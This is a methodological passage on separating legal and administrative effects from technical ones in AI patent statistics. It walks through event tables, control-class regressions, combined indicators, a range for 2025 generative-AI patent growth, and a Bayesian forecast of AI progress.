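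Vocabulary in AI changes quickly, so a patent that uses a fashionable name for an old method looks novel in text-based measures. AI drafting tools may make unrelated applications seem closer than they are by giving them similar phrasing. Translating Chinese applications introduces further errors. A measure that depends on resemblance to later patents also suffers from truncation, as citations do.

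### Metrics for the first two years

Two years after an application is published, there can be very little evidence of its influence. Even an improvement filed on the day of publication will not itself be published for another eighteen months. Two years of data therefore cover only follow-up inventions filed in the first six months, and few of those will have been granted as patents with a printed list of citations. The data are a little better for European and international applications, because their offices usually publish the examiner's search report with the application or soon after.

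| Metric | First usable | Use within two years of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Papers mentioned in the description | At publication | Yes, to follow how fast a research result spreads |
| New terms in the text | At publication | Yes, after a check for renamed methods |
| Foreign publication within twelve months | One year later | Yes, as a sign of expected commercial value |
| Examiners' citations, relative to field and month | About two years later | Only to pick out a few unusual patents |
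| Similarity to later applications | About three years later | No |
| Estimated lifetime citations | At least five years after grant | No |
| CD index | Five years after grant | No |

Citation centrality predicts improvement rates better than patent counts do, but it needs three years of citations after grant. At the end of 2026, it can therefore cover only patents granted through 2023, and applicants filed nearly all of those before ChatGPT's release. The CD index covers only patents granted through 2021.

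## Separate legal effects from technical ones and state the forecast

In practice, several distortions affect the same patent series in the same year, so a forecaster who has estimated each one separately still has to judge how much of a rise in AI patents reflects better technology. The five steps below start with a list of dates and end with a probability.

### Step 1: Make a dated table of events

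The forecaster should list the legal and administrative changes that could have moved the series before looking at the series itself. Patent offices change something almost every year, so anyone who starts from a jump in a chart and then looks for a cause will find one. Each entry needs a date, the series that the event affects, the expected sign and the delay. These are the events most likely to matter for AI counts up to the end of 2026:

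| Date | Event | Series affected | Expected sign | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | *Alice* ruling | American software and AI grants | Down | Weeks for rejections, months for grants |
| January 2019 | New eligibility guidance | American software and AI grants | Up | Weeks for rejections, months for grants |
| June 2021 | China ends subsidies for applications | Chinese filings | Down | None for filings, up to 18 months for published families |
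| January 2023 | New code for combined neural networks | Counts by printed code | Up | None |
| January 2025 | Higher American fees | American filings | Up before the date, down after it | None |
| From early 2025 | Campaign to cut the American backlog | American grants | Up | One to two years |
| 2025 | Publication of SoftBank's applications | Japanese and worldwide families | Up | 18 months or more after filing |
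| December 2025 | *Desjardins* enters the examiners' manual | American AI grants | Up | A few months to a year and a half |
| 2026 | New Canadian instructions on eligibility | Canadian software grants | Unclear | Probably months |

Choosing the date can be difficult because a decision such as *Desjardins* has four possible ones. According to USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025), a panel decided the case on September 26, 2025, and the office made it binding on the appeal board on November 4. A December 5 memo revised the examiners' manual with immediate effect, according to Law360's *USPTO's New Patentability Focus Helps Emerging Tech*. Rogitz reports that the office updated its advice on declarations on April 30, 2026.

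The table uses the December date because examiners mostly react to their own office's instructions. According to Crouch, even *Alice* took effect so quickly because Michelle Lee, who led the office, pushed examiners to adopt it immediately. A forecaster who tried all four dates and kept the one that fitted best would be more likely to find an effect that isn't there.

Press coverage can help show whether an effect is positive or negative, but it is a poor guide to the effect's size. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reported in February that the office had been treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years. Borella and DeGroft (2026) were more cautious, because the appeal board still upheld 84.9% of eligibility rejections in 2025 as a whole.

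If the size of an event's effect has been estimated, the forecaster should write the estimate next to the event. The 2019 guidance probably caused a one-time rise of 2% to 7% in grants in the affected classes. If a regression later attributes a 40% rise in AI grants to the guidance, that figure includes the effects of other causes as well.

Comparing countries can help separate legal effects from technical ones. Esmaili (2026) reports in *Beyond the 'Actual Invention'* that Canada has materially changed how it tells examiners to judge eligibility. If allowances for the same AI families rise at the same moment in Canada and in another country that changed its rules at a different time, the rules are an unlikely cause. Unchanged law can also rule out an explanation. Brachmann reported that the Supreme Court turned away two eligibility appeals in November 2026, so a new ruling there can't explain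 a break in American grants at the end of the year.

### Step 2: Compare AI classes with control classes

A control class is a technology class that faces the same office, fees and backlog as AI but not the change under study. The forecaster needs monthly or quarterly counts for several AI classes and several control classes, starting a few years before the event. The regression is:

$$\ln Y_{kt} = \alpha_k + \tau_t + \gamma\,(AI_k \times t) + \delta\,(AI_k \times After_t) + \varepsilon_{kt}$$

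- $Y_{kt}$ is the number of patents or applications in class k and period t. The logarithm turns every effect into a percentage, so classes of different sizes are comparable.
- $\alpha_k$, the class effect, absorbs lasting differences in size between classes.
- $\tau_t$, the period effect, absorbs whatever moves all classes by the same percentage in one period, such as a general fee rise.
- $\gamma$ is the AI trend. $AI_k$ is 1 for AI classes and 0 for the others, so γ measures how much faster AI was already growing.
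- $\delta$ is the AI-after-event term. $After_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so δ measures how far AI classes moved away from their usual lead over the others.
- $\varepsilon_{kt}$ is random error.

An invented example shows how the calculation works with one year after the event:

| Log growth per year | Before the event | Year of the event |
|---|---|---|
| AI classes | 0.18 | 0.30 |
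| Control classes | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.13 | 0.20 |

AI was already growing 0.13 a year faster than the control classes, so γ is 0.13. In the year of the event it grew 0.20 faster, so δ is 0.07, a rise of about 7%. Without the trend term, the forecaster would attribute the whole 0.20 to the event.

Ignoring the existing trend can reverse the sign of a legal change's estimated effect. PatentWorld's *Patent Law & Policy*, a web page of charts on American patents, sets grants in 2013 at 100. By 2024 the examining units most affected by *Alice* had reached 129.2 and the others 102.7. Comparing the two implies that *Alice*, which made software harder to patent, raised software grants by 26%. PatentWorld suggests that applicants adapted their claims. That is probably part of the explanation, but software grants could also have been growing faster all along.

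If grants to the affected units were already growing 2.1 percentage points a year faster than grants to the comparison units before the ruling, that trend explains the entire gap. If they were growing 4 points faster, the gap in log grants should have reached 0.44 after eleven years. It was only 0.23, so the ruling would have reduced their grants by about 19%. Small errors in the trend add up over a long window, so it is safer to estimate the trend γ from the years before the event and to measure the effect δ over only two or three years after it.

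Toole and Pairolero used a regression of this kind for *Alice*. They left out the trend term because the chance of a rejection doesn't grow steadily the way AI counts do. Their groups differed in two of the months before the ruling, but that could be chance. If the 16 months they tested were independent, luck alone would produce two or more such gaps about one time in five.

Their joint test of all these months is harder to interpret because they report rejecting the hypothesis that the groups differed, which is the usual hypothesis stated backwards. If they ran the usual test, the rejection is evidence against the design, though with over a million applications even a trivial difference can lead to rejection.

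The standard error of the *Alice* estimate, about 0.15 points on an effect of 4.66, is probably too small because it allows for unequal variance but not for the habits and news that applications in the same class share. Having only a handful of AI classes makes this problem worse. A simple remedy is to rerun the regression for each control class, treating that class as if it were the AI class. With 19 control classes, the real AI estimate would exceed all 19 false ones by chance one time in twenty.

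### Where the comparison fails

**Anticipation.** If AI applicants rush to file before a stricter rule takes effect and applicants in the control classes don't, δ comes out too low by about twice the share of a year's filings that the AI applicants moved earlier. If applicants in every field rush equally, the period effects absorb the rush and δ is still correct.

Dropping the months around the date removes most of this error. Toole and Pairolero kept only applications filed before each event, but their method can't work for filing counts, which have to include later applications. The pool it leaves also shrinks over time as more of the old applications receive their first decision.

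**Control classes that also use AI.** If a share h of the applications in the control classes responds to the event as AI does, those classes move too, and the regression finds roughly:

$$\hat\delta \approx (1-h)\,\delta$$

When a quarter of the control applications involve AI, an analyst will measure a true effect of 0.20 as 0.15. Control classes without AI are increasingly hard to find, because engineers now use machine learning in drug design and engine control. An analyst can remove the AI documents from the control classes with a text classifier, but should use the same classifier version and threshold for every year.

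The estimate of δ includes the effects of everything that happened only to AI classes around that date. In a count by printed code, for example, no regression can separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of the new neural network code that followed two months later. Switching to a series that one of the events can't affect, here a text-based count, is better than adding terms to the regression.

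An analyst can sometimes compare types of application within AI. For example, a drop after January 2025 in late follow-up applications, but not in new AI applications, suggests that the extra American charge on late follow-ups is the cause. It is more honest to estimate one joint effect for a cluster of related events, such as the office's eligibility memoranda of December 2025. The analyst can also change the year in which the data start. Toole and Pairolero started in 2013 to avoid the aftermath of the 2010 *Bilski* ruling, and found nearly the same result when they started in 2011.

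Studies of individual applications can also overstate the law's effect. A 2017 study counted 1,694 American applications that their owners abandoned after eligibility rejections, although Europe or China had granted the same or similar patents. Engine, an advocacy group that opposes using that count to loosen the rules, examined a random tenth of them in *A Brief Case Study*. At the time of abandonment, eligibility was the only objection in 15% of cases. Another 61% faced several objections, and the rest had never faced an eligibility rejection or had already overcome it. Because the sample had only roughly 170 applications, the true share abandoned with eligibility as the only objection could be about 10% to 20%. Even at 20%, most of the 1,694 faced other objections or had no outstanding eligibility objection.

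### Step 3: Combine indicators where no control class exists

A worldwide rush to patent AI affects AI everywhere and nothing else, so there is no control class to compare it with. An analyst can instead combine several indicators and extract what they have in common. The economists Jean Lanjouw and Mark Schankerman used this method in 2004 to measure the quality of individual patents, combining each patent's number of claims, the citations it received, the citations it made and the size of its family. They found that several indicators together gave a much less noisy measure of quality than a single one.

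The method assumes that each indicator x reflects a hidden quantity q, here the amount of invention, plus an error of its own:

$$x_{jt} = b_j\,q_t + e_{jt}$$

If each indicator and q have a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two indicators is the product of their weights, $b_j b_k$. Three indicators are therefore enough to find all the weights. With correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30:

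$$b_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.40}{0.30} = 0.64$$

So $b_1$ is 0.8, and the others are 0.6 and 0.5. The first indicator follows invention most closely and gets the most weight in the combined index. For a time series, the analyst should first convert each indicator to yearly growth, since any two rising series will correlate.

Legal shocks break the assumption that the errors are unrelated. A rule change that makes patents more attractive can raise filings, claims and foreign applications together. If z stands for such shocks and $c_j$ for each indicator's response to them, the correlation becomes:

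$$r_{jk} = b_j b_k + c_j c_k$$

If three patent indicators each have a weight of 0.5 on invention and 0.6 on legal shocks, the correlation between any two is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. An analyst who assumes a single common cause would estimate weights of 0.78 and report a strong common signal, but 59% of that common movement comes from legal shocks. Adding more indicators like these makes the index more precise but does not reduce the legal distortion.

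The remedy is to include at least two indicators that patent law can't affect, such as AI research papers and measured gains in computing efficiency. Suppose an outside indicator has a weight of 0.5 on invention, so that it correlates at 0.25 with each patent indicator. If it is the only outside indicator, the single-cause model still fits perfectly by giving it a weight of 0.32, which makes it look like a poor measure. With two such indicators, the model predicts that they correlate with each other at only 0.10, but the actual correlation is 0.25. That mismatch reveals the second common cause, provided the outside indicators don't share a shock of their own, such as a wave of publicity.

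Combining indicators also makes sense only if they move together. In WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026), published applications in computer technology under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), which lets a company start filing in many countries with one application, fell by 9% between 2022 and 2025, whereas AI patent families nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025. Microsoft's published PCT applications fell from 1,237 in 2024 to 554 in 2025, which probably reflects its filing policy rather than its research. A forecaster should report PCT applications and patent families separately, because an average would hide their opposite trends.

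### Step 4: Report a range

The worked example starts from the 85% growth in generative AI families in 2025 that is left after removing SoftBank. If the control classes grew by $g_C$, adjusted growth is:

$$g_{adj} = \frac{1 + 0.85}{(1 + g_C)^{\kappa}} - 1$$

The exponent κ measures how strongly AI filings respond to whatever moved the control classes. It is 1 if they respond as strongly as the control classes, 2 if twice as strongly and 0 if not at all. AI filings could well respond more strongly, as they probably do to cheaper drafting. A forecaster can estimate κ from an earlier event unrelated to AI, such as the American fee change of October 2020. The estimate is the response of the AI classes divided by that of the control classes.

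No published figure gives the worldwide growth of patent families outside AI, so the forecaster must choose a substitute. Most families published in 2025 date from mid-2023 to mid-2024, and WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2025) reports that patent filings in all technologies grew 4.9% in 2024. Chinese invention applications, which matter most here, also grew about 5% a year from 2020 to 2024.

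Even 5% is probably too high for a control, because the total includes AI. WIPO (2026) puts worldwide applications at 3.9 million in 2025, up 6%, which implies a rise of about 170,000 in 2024. AI patent families grew by roughly 100,000 a year between 2023 and 2025. If the timing matches, AI accounted for more than half of the increase, and all other applications grew only about 2%.

The PCT figures are broken down by field, and none of the obvious controls grew much in 2025. Medical technology fell by 3.0%, and engines, pumps and turbines rose by 0.4%. Digital communication rose by 6.1%, but it is a poor control because Huawei alone files about a seventh of the field's applications. The PCT figures are better suited to adjusting counts of international families than counts of all applications, since PCT applications make up only about 7% of the total.

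The remaining candidate for comparison is the rest of AI. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* puts the generative share of AI families at 6.1% in 2023 and 8.7% in 2025. Other AI families therefore rose from about 216,000 to 397,000, or 36% a year. Subtracting this growth removes any AI-wide rush to file, but also real progress in the rest of AI.

| Growth of the control | No response (κ = 0) | Equal response (κ = 1) | Double response (κ = 2) |
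|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, all technologies | 85% | 76% | 68% |
| 15%, an assumed middle case | 85% | 61% | 40% |
| 36%, other AI patents | 85% | 36% | – |

The 15% applies if about a third of the extra growth in other AI patents came from filing habits and the rest from invention. The last cell is empty because growth in other AI patents already includes any stronger response that AI patenting has to general changes.

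Changes common to all technologies thus explain at most 17 of the 85 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from filing habits specific to AI, which ordinary control classes can't reveal. A fair estimate is that generative AI invention, as far as patents measure it, grew by about 35% to 85% in 2025. The lower end assumes that the whole rise in other AI patents came from filing habits. It also mixes a one-year rate with a two-year average. If every rate is an average for 2023 to 2025, growth without SoftBank is 58% a year and the adjusted figure is only 16%.

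The evidence that growth accelerated is stronger than the evidence for how large the growth was. Generative AI families grew about 35% in 2024. To bring the 85% growth in 2025 down to that rate, the control would have to have grown about 37% more in 2025 than in 2024, and no series for all technologies shows a difference close to that. A filing rush confined to generative AI could still have produced the acceleration.

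### Step 5: Turn the result into a forecast

The forecaster next has to say what the patents are supposed to predict, and "fast AI progress" is too vague. A usable question would be whether the cost of reaching a fixed score on a named test will fall at least tenfold in the next calendar year. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 40% probability that it will, and counts adjusted patent growth above 50% as a surge.

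Bayes' rule needs two more probabilities: how likely a surge is if progress is fast, and how likely it is otherwise. With 80% and 60%:

$$P(\text{fast} \mid \text{surge}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.32}{0.68} \approx 47\%$$

The forecast rises by only seven points because a surge is likely either way. Cheaper drafting, a rush to build portfolios and delayed publication can all produce one while progress stays ordinary. The absence of a surge would be stronger evidence:

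$$P(\text{fast} \mid \text{no surge}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.08}{0.32} = 25\%$$

The 80% and 60% are judgements, but Benson and Magee's data on 28 technologies allow a rough check. In those data, the correlation between the number of patents and the improvement rate was 0.33. If both follow a bell curve, a technology that improves faster than the median has about a 61% chance of having more patents than the median, against 39% for a slower one. The ratio is about 1.5, close to the 1.33 used above. At the ends of the correlation's 95% interval, it would be 0.9 or 2.5. The ratio could also be different for changes within one field over time.

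The calculation so far treats the surge as certain, but step 4 produced a range that includes growth below 50%. If the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that adjusted growth really exceeded 50%, the two answers should be averaged with that weight, a method that comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

$$0.75 \times 47\% + 0.25 \times 25\% \approx 42\%$$

After all the corrections, a near-doubling of generative AI patents moves the forecast from 40% to 42%.

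Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice, because filings, families, grants and citations largely describe the same inventions and react to the same rules. Treating five such series as independent, each with a ratio of 1.33, would raise the forecast to 74%. The second probability must also account for what the forecaster already knows. Anyone who has seen AI test results from 2023 and 2024 has probably already allowed for the progress behind the families published in 2025, so the ratio should be even closer to 1.

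The series deserves no weight at all in these cases:

- The forecaster would expect the same patent figures under fast and slow progress, so the ratio is 1.
- A direct measure of the same capability already covers the period in which companies filed the applications.
- An event in the table falls inside the window, and its plausible effect is as large as the change in the series.
- The sign of the change depends on which reasonable control class or method of identifying AI the analyst chooses.

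### Signs that a forecast has skipped these steps

News reports make it easy to skip the adjustments. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) describes the fastest growth in filings in nearly a decade and cites WIPO's director general, who thinks AI and other digital technologies are accelerating innovation. The 6% growth covers every technology, and the breakdown by field ends in 2024. Signs of trouble in a published forecast include:

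- A total for all technologies, or for one country, used as evidence about AI.
- A growth rate with no mention of whether it counts applications, families or grants, or of the date behind each year.
- A first or last year that falls next to a fee change, a new classification code or an eligibility ruling.
- No second growth rate without the largest filers.
- No control class, or one that consists largely of software.
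- A falling rejection rate read as a sign of better inventions.
- A single adjusted number without a range.
- A large change in the forecast with no estimate of how likely the same patent figures would be under slow progress.
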